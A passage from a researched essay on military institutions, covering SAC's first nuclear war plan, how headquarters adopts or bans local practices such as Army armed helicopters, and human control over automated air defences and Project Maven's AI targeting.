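Polaris made the argument urgent because the Navy would soon have its own strategic missiles. The Air Force had wanted to put the submarines under SAC. Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer, recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he advised dropping this demand, which the other services would have fought hard, and asking for a single war plan instead. A joint staff based next to SAC in Omaha would write the plan. Power, who now commanded SAC, agreed reluctantly.

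Defense Secretary Thomas Gates took up the idea in August 1960. Burke appealed to Eisenhower, and the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record* contains his notes of the two-hour meeting. The president called the matter "merely a procedural problem". He thought there was general agreement on having one plan and that the dispute was over who would write it. Burke answered that if SAC wrote the target list and the plan, both would be completely different from what the Joint Staff would produce. Eisenhower let SAC go ahead, on condition that the Joint Chiefs and the services could analyse and correct the result before he made a final decision.

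A few days later Burke told Gates that SAC's list could change weapons requirements, force levels and "the whole budget procedure", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. Gates expected the opposite, that a joint staff would let the Joint Chiefs gain control of SAC.

According to Blackburn, a naval officer, the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff had 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines. Burke complained in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that Air Force officers held every key post except deputy director, and that nearly all of them also had jobs on SAC's staff. Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders met in Omaha on 1 and 2 December 1960 and approved the plan after a briefing by Power and his staff. Nobody at the meeting had studied the plan, and the target list was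 not yet available.

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, took effect on 1 April 1961. A strike by the forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 targets, and a strike by the full force would have sent more than 3,200 weapons to about 1,050 targets (the documents list both 1,060 and 1,043), according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004) and later releases. The plan targeted the Soviet Union, China and their allies, whether or not each was at war with the United States. Its options differed mainly in how much warning there was, and therefore how many forces would be ready to launch.

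SAC's working methods account for much of the scale. To rank targets, SAC gave points to military sites under one system and to cities under another. The two scores could not be combined, so the planners invented a third kind of point, which Burke said had "no real mathematical validity". Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who had gone to Omaha in November, reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the planners worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgment. Like the charts at the Polaris office, the computers made the work look more rigorous than it was.

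The required certainty of success mattered even more. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one arrives is 84 per cent with two weapons, about 94 with three and about 97 with four. A planner therefore needs two weapons for 75 per cent certainty and four for 95. The Joint Chiefs' minimum was 75 per cent. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) and *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) report that the planners averaged 85 and demanded 95 for targets that directly threatened the United States. Burke noted that extra weapons add very little at such levels.

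In 1948 the planners expected an atomic offensive to kill 2.7 million people. By 1955 the estimate was 60 million. For the full SIOP-62, Rosenberg gives 285 million dead in the Soviet Union and China. In a June 1961 report, the Joint Chiefs put the toll at about 108 million dead in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland.

### What Eisenhower, Kennedy and McNamara could change

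Eisenhower told his naval aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". He wondered whether SAC should strike each target once instead of ten times (Burr, 2004, *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*). But he had less than two months left in office, and Kistiakowsky himself had recommended putting the plan into effect and reviewing the procedures before the next plan.

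On 13 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed President Kennedy on the nuclear war plan. The text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), presents the plan as the best use of American nuclear forces in an initial attack. Wyrick (2016), in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that Kennedy rejected the plan as unusable and that it became obsolete at that moment, but it stayed in force for almost eleven more months because there was nothing to replace it. Carl Kaysen, an economist advising Kennedy, had already questioned whether the plan's concepts suited the Berlin crisis. A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum of 8 September 1961 explained to a general who Kaysen was and warned that he was said to have considerable influence.

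McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, went further. In May 1961 his office sent the commanders new ideas about nuclear planning, drafted by Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon official. McNamara wanted to be able to spare cities at first and keep weapons in reserve to threaten them later. Power saw no need for this and planned to keep following the existing guidance. The Joint Chiefs then wrote more detailed instructions than they had ever given, with five main attack options. Two of them were for striking first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was imminent.

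The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect on 1 August 1962. The planners counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, so McNamara got some of the flexibility he wanted. But the guidance still called for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites, and the plan aimed about 80 weapons at greater Moscow. Whatever their motives, the planners had serious objections to the idea of a selective war. They doubted that the Soviet side would respond by sparing American cities, or that communications would survive well enough for anyone to direct such a war.

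McNamara did not attempt another thorough revision, and SIOP-63 shaped American war planning until the mid-1970s. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. In 1974 the Defense Department put his guidance into a written directive, but Burr finds that such options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) suggests this was because no civilians scrutinized the Omaha staff's work closely enough to see whether presidents were getting the additional choices they kept asking for.

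### How much the planners decided

SAC always had some policy to work from, but its presidential mandate was vague, and Eisenhower kept it vague on purpose. In 1956 his defence secretary ruled that planners should assume the use of nuclear weapons "from the outset" of any general war, and Gates reaffirmed the principle in 1960. Eisenhower had also approved SAC's methods before SAC applied them to everyone else. Kistiakowsky found that the Omaha staff was following its orders, which rested on a study that Eisenhower had approved. But he added that the study had followed SAC's earlier war plans rather closely, so the new plan refined and expanded them.

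Historians emphasize different causes. Rosenberg stresses both presidents' choices and the planners' momentum. Wyrick, a missile officer who wrote his thesis at the Air Force's university, traces the plan to theories of strategic bombing that instructors taught in the 1920s and 1930s. He argues that those theories did not change because SAC was isolated, punished rule-breaking harshly, and rewarded loyalty generously. His explanation resembles White's account of how past work shaped cyber doctrine.

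Self-interest is another explanation. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, thought SAC's officers wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because it brought prestige, more forces and a larger budget. But he was a naval officer, and the Navy was promoting its own programme. In 1960 and 1961 it argued for "finite deterrence", a smaller nuclear force, but more powerful interests defeated the proposal, according to the National Security Archive. Phil Walton, who later worked on SAC's war-planning computers, wrote in reply to the Unredacted article that there was never any such thing as overkill. He said planners had to aim several weapons at each important target because fewer than half of the bombers and early missiles were on alert at any time.

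Unreliable weapons justify some duplication, but they don't explain why the planners ignored fire. The historian Lynn Eden, whose book Burr summarizes, found that Air Force analysts had used their experience in the Second World War to work out how to predict blast damage, and had a numerical system for it by the early 1950s. They knew that nuclear explosions start huge fires but considered these too unpredictable to include. At a test in 1953, the testers made a house highly resistant to fire so that they could measure the blast better. Eden estimates, conservatively, that fire would double the damage. Leaving it out made each weapon look weaker than it was, which raised the number planners thought they needed.

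No president had asked the planners to leave fire out of their damage estimates, and the omission is the clearest sign that their habits shaped the plan independently of national policy. Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky all objected in 1960. The planning staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage that the war planners could have used. In the early 1990s, thirty years after the objections, the staff's deputy director, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, cancelled the research. Colley, a naval officer like Burke, said "To my mind, fire is gravy" and saw no need to measure it.

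## How headquarters adopts, forbids or replaces a local practice

When Eisenhower let Strategic Air Command (SAC) write the first national war plan, he turned SAC's way of choosing targets into central policy. Headquarters can also forbid a local practice, replace it with its own version, or leave it alone. Whichever it chooses, it may not know what people are doing, or may lack the money, working substitute, or control over promotions it needs.

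### What each response needs

Headquarters can adopt a practice most easily when it is an object that anyone can look at. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) describes how Floyd Holley, a US Marine in Afghanistan, got tired of feeling for buried bombs with his bare hands and made a hooked tool out of bamboo, duct tape and a farmer's scythe. The Marine Corps mass-produced the "Holley stick" and issued it to every unit going there. Drones took longer to adopt. In 2021 an Army division flew commercial drones on tethers from its fighting vehicles, an idea from its own intelligence section, and four years later the drones were still on their way to becoming a regular Army programme. Adoption can go wrong when headquarters copies only what it can see, as managers did with the Polaris office's charts, or approves something it has not examined, as Gates and the Joint Chiefs did with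 SAC's plan.

When headquarters bans a practice, it needs a way to check whether people comply. It can easily block a website on office computers, but it can't easily find out what someone types into a private phone. If it forbids a method without offering another, some people will keep using the forbidden one in secret because they still have the work to do, and headquarters will lose the information it would need to write a better rule.

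Replacement deals with that problem but usually costs the most, since headquarters must build or buy the substitute and keep paying for it. Users will compare the substitute with what they had. Even a good one can deteriorate if headquarters assigns it to people with other priorities.

Leaving a practice alone carries risks that are easy to overlook. Sometimes headquarters does so deliberately, as when Moffett gave Reeves room to experiment on Langley, and sometimes nobody at the top knows there is anything to decide. Useful practices can then vanish along with the people who invented them, as Kollars found with the soldiers who armed their trucks. Harmful ones can last until other people's work depends on them.

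### The Army's helicopters

The US Army's aircraft drew all four responses in less than twenty years. After the Air Force became a separate service in 1947, the Army kept some small aircraft for jobs such as spotting for the artillery. Air Force leaders feared that larger Army aircraft would take over their work, so the two services agreed on limits, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later set some himself. The empty-weight limits below come from Horwood's *Interservice Rivalry and Airpower in the Vietnam War* (2006).

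| Date | Who set the limits | Army aeroplanes | Army helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1949 | Army and Air Force chiefs | 2,500 lb | 4,000 lb |
| October 1951 | Army and Air Force secretaries | No limit | No limit |
| November 1952 | Army and Air Force secretaries | 5,000 lb | No limit |
| November 1956 | Defense Secretary Wilson | 5,000 lb | 20,000 lb |

The weight limit was easy to check, but it did not cap the number of aircraft. The Army had 1,721 aircraft in 1951 and 4,887 in 1962. Wilson also made exceptions. He let the Army buy the Caribou, a Canadian transport plane of about 17,000 pounds, partly to make up for the loss of its longer-range missiles to the Air Force.

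The Air Force did not much want helicopters. *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the Army's paratroop generals, quotes an unnamed Air Force general who in 1950 called the helicopter "no good as an air vehicle". The Air Force still formed squadrons to carry troops by helicopter, mainly to keep the Army from doing it. The Army insisted it had no use for these squadrons in the combat zone, and in 1956 the Air Force assigned them other work. After that, headquarters had no ready substitute for the Army's own helicopters.

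The rule on weapons was stricter. Wilson's 1956 memorandum expressly forbade Army aircraft to provide close air support (attacks on enemy troops near one's own), which was the Air Force's job. Shortly after the Korean War, Colonel Edward Rowny, who taught infantry tactics at Fort Benning in Georgia, held voluntary, off-duty sessions on the theory of armed helicopters. His superiors summoned him to Washington, rebuked him for stirring up rivalry between the services and ordered him to stop. The Army's chief of staff had heard about the sessions from Henry Jackson, a congressman and reserve captain who had attended one and wanted Rowny's ideas to become doctrine.

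Colonel Jay Vanderpool's team at the Army's aviation school at Fort Rucker, Alabama, mounted machine guns and Swiss rockets on helicopters and fired them on 5 July 1956. The team had no budget, worked in secret on nights and weekends, broke many regulations and sometimes stole what it needed. It also rewrote the 1936 horse cavalry manual with "helicopter" in place of "horse", which helped older generals follow its argument.

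In *The Army Gets an Air Force* (1980), the political scientist Frederic Bergerson treats methods like these as insurgency inside a bureaucracy. The label suits the methods better than the people, because senior generals supported the experiments. General Willard Wyman, who headed Continental Army Command, had authorized the Fort Rucker experiments in June. General Hamilton Howze, the first director of Army aviation, tacitly approved of them. He owed his post to General James Gavin, a wartime paratroop commander who had been publicly calling for a "sky cavalry". Vanderpool was thus protected by one part of Army headquarters, although another part had silenced Rowny.

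In 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had his office review the Army's aviation plans. Colonel Robert Williams, an Army pilot on the secretary's staff, and then his successor, Colonel Edwin Powell, were assigned to draft the reply. They wrote two memoranda telling the Army to take a bold new look at mobility and to protect new ideas from "veto or dilution by conservative staff review". They also proposed Howze as head of the study and suggested its members. McNamara signed on 19 April 1962, and Williams later said the text was almost exactly his own. That August, according to *Aviation Position Paper for Cyrus Vance*, another staff officer wrote eight pages on the services' responsibilities for aviation for the Army secretary to sign and send to McNamara. Army staff officers were thus drafting letters both to and from McNamara, although he held the authority.

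The Howze Board consisted largely of supporters of air mobility, so its conclusion was fairly predictable. On 20 August 1962 it recommended turning five of the Army's sixteen divisions into air assault divisions with 459 aircraft each, and more than doubling the Army's total number of aircraft to 10,608. McNamara accepted the idea but approved only a single test division. The plan would have raised spending on Army aviation in fiscal year 1964 from $371 million to $1.12 billion, and he thought the board had not fully considered what the Air Force could contribute.

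The Air Force proposed a replacement, a plan from a board led by General Gabriel Disosway. Ordinary divisions would keep their vehicles and artillery, and Air Force transports and fighters would make them more mobile. In the autumn of 1964 the two services tested their ideas in separate exercises, held hundreds of miles apart at almost the same time, so no single team could watch both. Williams, by then a general, ran the evaluation of the Army's division. The Joint Chiefs then cancelled the Air Force's next exercise over the objection of General LeMay, now the Air Force chief of staff. Horwood concludes that nobody ever truly compared the two plans, and he thinks the Air Force's may have been more flexible. The Army's test division became the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile) on 1 July 1965 and had orders for Vietnam before the end of the month.

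On 6 April 1966 the Army and Air Force chiefs of staff, Harold Johnson and John McConnell, agreed that the Army would give up its Caribous and the Air Force would accept the Army's helicopters, including armed ones. Air Force/Space Digest (1966) summarized this on its cover as helicopters for the Army and fixed-wing aircraft for the Air Force, though the Army kept some aeroplanes for observation. Army crews had been flying armed helicopters in Vietnam for years, and the Air Force had effectively lost the argument there already. Both chiefs also wanted to settle the matter quickly, because they faced a possible investigation by Congress and the Defense Department and wanted an agreement before the Navy and the Marines had a say.

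The Caribou's later history shows how a replacement can fail. The Air Force gradually absorbed the planes into its general transport system and did not replace the ones it lost. Congress and the defense secretary's office were reluctant to pay for a successor, and the Air Force preferred to spend on bombers, fighters and larger transports. By 1971 the role had lapsed, and the Army used helicopters instead, even for jobs that a small plane might have done better.

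Some form of helicopter warfare would probably have come without the rule-breakers. The Marines had published a manual for it in 1948, the Korean War had shown what helicopters could carry, and the Kennedy administration wanted forces for guerrilla wars. The aviators' influence is clearer in the details, namely that the Army rather than the Air Force flew the helicopters and that they carried guns.

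### British fighters in the 1930s

Britain's Air Staff, which led the Royal Air Force, had long held that the best defence against bombers was to bomb the enemy harder, and it wanted to spend its money on bombers. Government ministers worried more about surviving a German attack. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, pressed the Air Ministry to give priority to fighters, which were also cheaper, and the Cabinet backed him.

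This is one of the main cases behind Barry Posen's argument about civilians and mavericks. His British maverick is Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command since 1936 and was connecting the new radar stations to control rooms that directed fighters by radio. Inskip could move money, but he could not have designed that system. McNamara similarly depended on Williams and Howze.

The ministers may deserve less credit. The RAF had inherited a network of observers and control rooms from the defence of London in the First World War. Dowding had sat on the Air Council, the RAF's governing body, since 1930, so he was hardly an outsider. Rosen studied a wider set of innovations and found that civilian leaders had little influence on them. But the Air Staff would probably have kept putting bombers first if the Cabinet had let it. The order took effect quickly because Dowding already had a system to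 spend the money on.

### Who gets promoted

Stephen Rosen himself argues that, in peacetime, a new way of fighting takes hold when respected senior officers create "a new promotion pathway for junior officers practicing a new way of war" (quoted by Greco). The law that reserved carrier commands for naval aviators is the clearest example so far. The Army's cyber branch is a cautionary case because its technical experts still face central promotion boards. The process is slow because the junior officers have to become senior ones. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) reports that, in Rosen's account, it often takes decades.

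Officers who take up a new practice can be promoted without having a separate branch. Army aviators did not get their own branch until 1983, but Williams retired as a lieutenant general, and Colonel John Tolson, whom Gavin had sent to Fort Benning to work out helicopter tactics, later commanded the 1st Cavalry Division in Vietnam. Commanders can also use their power over careers to favour the wrong qualities. General Harry Kinnard, who led the test division, thought paratroopers adapted best to helicopters, and he removed a capable and popular battalion commander for having no parachute badge.

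Headquarters can favour a practice in its speeches while its promotion boards punish the people who use it. Colonel H. R. McMaster became known in Iraq for the kind of counterinsurgency the Army later wrote into doctrine, yet boards twice passed him over for general. CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, cites contemporary accounts that he was selected in 2008 only because General David Petraeus came back from Iraq to chair the board. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, reports that the Air Force was more systematic about drones, creating two new career fields and offering incentives to pilots who switched from crewed aircraft.

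Greco calls the sample behind Rosen's rule small, and lists radar, carrier aviation and amphibious assault. All three were large changes in how a service fights. A rule about who checks a report before it goes out probably doesn't need a new career path, but it does need supervisors who don't mark people down for the extra time it takes.

### Does change from below last?

Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe, two US Army officers, argued in *The Innovation Imperative* (Small Wars Journal, August 2025) that the Army was wrong to expect lasting change from the bottom up. They criticized a programme that let units try out new equipment quickly, and the broader initiative that followed it in May. Units can alter their tools within weeks, they wrote, but changing a whole army's doctrine takes senior leaders who understand the technology, accept the risk and spread the result. Their main example is Ukraine,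 where units modify drones faster than Russia's more centralized forces do, but the army has not standardized the changes and still uses some outdated concepts.

In *Deviance and Innovation* (2024), Drake and McClain, a Marine and an Air Force officer, point out that change imposed from above can fade. Robert Gates, as defense secretary, forced the services to buy mine-resistant vehicles in the late 2000s, but they later returned to their earlier priorities, perhaps for good reasons. The Marine Corps published a new doctrine, *Warfighting*, in 1989. More than thirty years later, according to the paper, Marines use its vocabulary but mostly operate as they did before. Drake and McClain blame a culture that treats any departure from routine as misconduct. They want leaders to make room for useful rule-breaking and connect the people who do it with sponsors.

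Revels and Uribe say that support from above is necessary, and Drake and McClain show that it is not enough. The helicopter case supports both claims, because a general backed the aviators at nearly every stage, but the generals still needed Vanderpool's team to find out whether a helicopter could fire a rocket.

Both articles are about innovations that need money, equipment and doctrine. Many working norms need none of these. The idea that patching computers was second-class work, for example, lasted for years without anyone funding it. Many AI practices are also habits, so the argument that an innovation needs a general's support is weaker for them than for new equipment.

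### When a local practice survives

The cases suggest five conditions that help a local practice survive once headquarters writes a policy. These conditions are inferred mostly from American military history, and several of the cases are famous because the practice survived. A practice that met most of the conditions and still disappeared would be evidence against them.

1. Headquarters would lose something it needs and has no substitute. By 1966 the Army in Vietnam depended on its helicopters, whereas the Air Force could offer larger planes in place of the Caribou. The test is what would stop working on the day of a ban, and what people could use instead.
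2. The practice fits the job as senior people understand it. Greco cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that the Army happily replaced horses with trucks but resisted machine guns, because they forced commanders to scatter their troops and give up close control. The test is whether the practice speeds up an accepted task or changes who makes the decisions.
3. Someone who knows the practice, and gains from it, helps to write the policy. Williams drafted McNamara's memoranda, and SAC's officers filled most of the key posts on the war-planning staff. The test is who sat on the drafting committee and where they had worked before.
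4. The practice can outlast the people who started it, because training, equipment or promotion rules now carry it. The test is whether newcomers learn it as a matter of course.
5. No outsider with the power to block the practice stands to lose by it, or else the unit has something to trade. The Army gave up its transport planes to keep its helicopters. For a police force or a company, the outsider might be a court, a regulator or a supplier.

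A local practice can survive only in part. The Army's aviators kept their armed helicopters but lost the Caribous and the armed aeroplanes that the Howze Board had also wanted. A policy can also keep a practice's name but drop what made it work, or ban a practice that people then continue under another name. It therefore helps to compare what people did before the policy with what they did a year later.

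A practice that needs few resources and that headquarters cannot see may last until somebody checks, even if it meets none of the five conditions. In Victoria, nobody reviewed the unit's old cases for signs of ChatGPT use until a lawyer noticed a strange sentence about a doll.

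## Human control over weapons: air defence systems and AI targeting

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that, through weapon design and crew training, armed forces have settled how much a person has to do when a partly automated weapon opens fire. These habits are harder to spot than the use of ChatGPT in Victoria, where reviewers could search old case files for the odd phrases it left behind.

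*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) distinguishes between norms that come from public deliberation and norms that come from practice. In public deliberation, diplomats and campaigners argue openly about what states should allow, and may write the answer into a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons in this way since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013.

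People who design weapons, train crews and operate the equipment create norms through practice, mostly out of public view. An engineer decides what the screen shows, an instructor tells the crew when to trust it, and the crew does what it has learned. After enough repetition, people regard this as the right way to work as well as the usual one. This de facto norm can extend across many countries. Bode finds that practice has reduced people's role in decisions to use force. Delegates at the UN talks have ignored this, distanced themselves from it or approved of it, but they have not examined it closely.

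In the debate over human control of weapons, an operator is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until they approve the attack, and "on the loop" if they supervise a weapon that will fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Air defence is useful for studying such norms because it became partly automatic long before the debate over AI weapons. In the Second World War, US Navy gunners followed attacking planes by hand while the gunsight corrected their aim. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies began to look for faster defences. One result was the American Phalanx gun, which entered service around 1980 and can detect, track and shoot at a missile by itself. About 89 states now operate some kind of air defence system.

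*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns or missiles that protect a ship or a base, eleven defend a wider area, and six counter ballistic missiles. For each system, the catalogue lists the upgrades, the automatic steps and, where available, how many targets it could handle at once and how long it took to fire after detecting one. Several of the short-range systems need about six seconds to fire, and the Russian S-400 needs nine or ten.

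The catalogue relies on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministry factsheets, think-tank reports and the press, so some entries may exaggerate what a product can do. Rules about when crews may use automatic mode are usually secret, and a system that can fire by itself may rarely do so. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite.

With each upgrade, air defence systems took over more of the work, and the operator went from controlling the weapon to watching it. Operators may watch for hours with nothing useful to do, which leaves them badly prepared when they have only a few seconds to decide whether the software has made a mistake.

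Bode and Watts then examined five cases in which air defences destroyed civilian or friendly aircraft.

| Date | System | Aircraft | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Aegis, on USS Vincennes | Iran Air Flight 655 | 290 | The crew thought a climbing airliner was a fighter descending towards the ship |
| March 2003 | Patriot | British Tornado | 2 | The software classified the jet as a missile |
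| April 2003 | Patriot | US Navy F-18 | 1 | The software misclassified the jet |
| July 2014 | Buk | Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 | 298 | The launcher apparently fired without its usual command vehicle and main radar |
| January 2020 | Tor-M1 | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | 176 | The crew reportedly took the airliner for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide |

The Patriot cases are the most useful because British and American investigators published so much about them. The US Army had used the system in automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Over the next twelve years it grew so confident in that mode that it cut operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people. The lieutenant who decided to fire on the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training, and the crew had about a minute to act. According to the British Ministry of Defence, crews learned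 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. But the Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, and it kept promising that a technical fix was close. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign hit friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts also cite a 1987 American law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences open fire. Congress wrote it with strategic missile defence in mind and never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, concluded that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the control station satisfied the requirement. As with the Victorian department's guidance, the people doing the work decided what a vague rule meant.

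Bode and Watts argue that operators' reduced role in specific decisions came to count as normal and appropriate, although no government had announced such a standard. Their catalogue of air defence systems and five disasters cannot establish what people considered appropriate. Statements about weapons already in service are better evidence. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people and let a human override them. This suggests that the practice has become normal, since even a group campaigning for a treaty seems to accept a supervisor who has only a few seconds to object.

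It is less clear that subunits made the practice normal. Manufacturers designed the automatic modes, and the Army, not the individual batteries, decided how much training Patriot crews received, so the crews mostly inherited the practice.

### A naval officer's objections

Bode and Hendrik Huelss repeat the air defence cases in their 2022 book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. In Air University Press's review, US Navy Commander Jason Highley objected that they chose five failures and ignored the much more numerous successes.

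That complaint is fair about safety, because without knowing how often crews fired correctly, or correctly held their fire, nobody can tell whether automation made mistakes more or less common. But it does not weaken the claim about norms. If a Phalanx destroys a missile while its operator watches, the operator has still done very little, even though the engagement succeeded. Successes can also strengthen the norm, even when they are exaggerated. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the real figure below 9 per cent, but Patriot's reputation helped to keep it in automatic mode in 2003.

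Highley also argues that human failure was the root cause every time, which might be a reason for more automation. That explanation fits the Vincennes fairly well, since the ship's display showed the airliner climbing and the captain of USS Sides, which had the same radar data, did not fire. It fits the Tornado badly, because the software produced the wrong answer and the crew followed its training.

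He is more convincing when he points out that Aegis in automatic mode follows people's instructions exactly, and that the crew can switch the mode off. Human control remains, but much of it moves to whoever sets the rules in advance. Bode and Watts accept that people have control at earlier stages, but they consider the moment of firing decisive. Anyone who thinks good rules written beforehand are enough will find their conclusion too pessimistic. The dispute is as much about the purpose of human control as about how air defence works.

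Highley's last objection is that the public has had ample opportunity to raise the alarm, and people did look into these systems. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy paid for seven years of research and changed the displays. A British board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot shootings. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* drew a UK parliamentary committee's attention to the air defence study. So Bode and Huelss go too far when they write that the integration of autonomous features "has not been questioned".

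Most of these inquiries examined how crews and software could work better together, rather than whether the machine should have the task at all. The Army restricted Patriot after 2003, requiring crews to get permission from Air Force controllers before firing. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly to wait for permission. Headquarters could therefore reverse the practice by order, but only by giving up much of the weapon's purpose.

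### From weapons to recommendations

Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) extends the argument to loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then explode on it. At least 15 armed forces have them. Most manufacturers say that a person approves or supervises each attack, but many of the weapons seem able to attack without approval. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 with both autonomous and manual modes. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously, and the company replied that an operator carries out every mission. A unit that already owns a weapon with an autonomous mode does not need to buy anything new to start using that mode.

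Bode also includes software that recommends targets but doesn't fire. It affects which targets people see, in what order and how fast. She expects it to change human control more widely than a weapon does, because people use it at many stages before anyone decides to shoot. The United States has the best-documented example, Maven.

### Project Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps

Project Maven began at the Pentagon, where Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, arrived in 2016 and persuaded the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, to concentrate on AI. Work created the Maven team in a memorandum dated 26 April 2017, according to SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018). Within a year, news of Google's involvement had started a public argument about whether technology companies should build algorithms for war.

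The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the team. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations and found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which sends troops to crises at short notice. General Michael Kurilla championed the idea there, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, led the effort. Probasco (2024) reconstructed their work in *Building the Tech Coalition* from interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and from watching one of the corps's exercises.

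The corps developed its methods in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year. Each exercise starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, discard those they could not lawfully attack, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. The software, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images with other sensor data, highlights what its image recognition detects, and passes strike requests up the chain of command.

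O'Callaghan gave the developers goals instead of fixed requirements. They had 90 days to build something, test it with soldiers and improve it, a cycle that matched the exercise dates. When soldiers noticed that changing weather was making the image recognition worse, they helped the developers improve it. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets, which left the team free to change direction. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped them as needed.

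Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. The comparison sets exercises against a real war and leaves out the engineers at all those companies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the same study for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but they may have confused time with staff, since going from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold cut. These figures measure efficiency, not how often the cell chose the wrong target.

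Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 did this with each member deciding alone, each member would have 72 seconds per decision, about as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

### Which routines came from where

The corps did not work alone, and several of the routines that now look like its own came from elsewhere.

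| Routine | Origin |
|---|---|
| A protected team with its own budget | Washington: Work's 2017 memorandum |
| Flexible contracts | Washington: Cukor's purchasing strategy, with the Army Research Laboratory managing the main contracts |
| Joining intelligence work to operations | Cukor's earlier papers, then the corps |
| A 90-day cycle tied to exercises | Mostly the corps, using a method common in commercial software |
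| A targeting cell of about 20 people | The corps |
| Judging the software by targeting efficiency | The corps, under Kurilla |
| Approval of each strike by the chain of command | Existing Army doctrine |

Strike approval is the routine that most directly affects human control, and the corps kept the existing steps, which the software carried in digital form. But the corps reduced the number of people who handled a target before it reached the approver, and sped up their work. A commander may sign the same request as before while knowing less about how carefully anyone has checked it.

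Moffett and Reeves divided the work on Langley in much the same way. But deckhands could see whether a plane had landed safely, while a targeting cell may never learn that it misidentified a building.

Other units came to the corps' exercises and connected their own equipment to the system. Several services and regional commands joined in October 2021, Space Force operations followed in February 2023, and NATO members took part that year. The software could limit what each user saw by role and clearance, which made it easier to share with allies. In 2025 NATO bought a version for its own operational headquarters. Kurilla left the corps to lead US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, and promoted the same rapid experimentation there. According to C4ISRNET, the corps was also exploring whether the approach could help commanders track their supplies.

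By March 2026 every American regional command used the system, as Manson reported in *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*. On 9 March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the department to make it a programme of record, an established programme with stable funding, by the end of September. He moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's central AI office, and made the Army responsible for future contracts with Palantir, which makes the software. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had appointed a new programme director.

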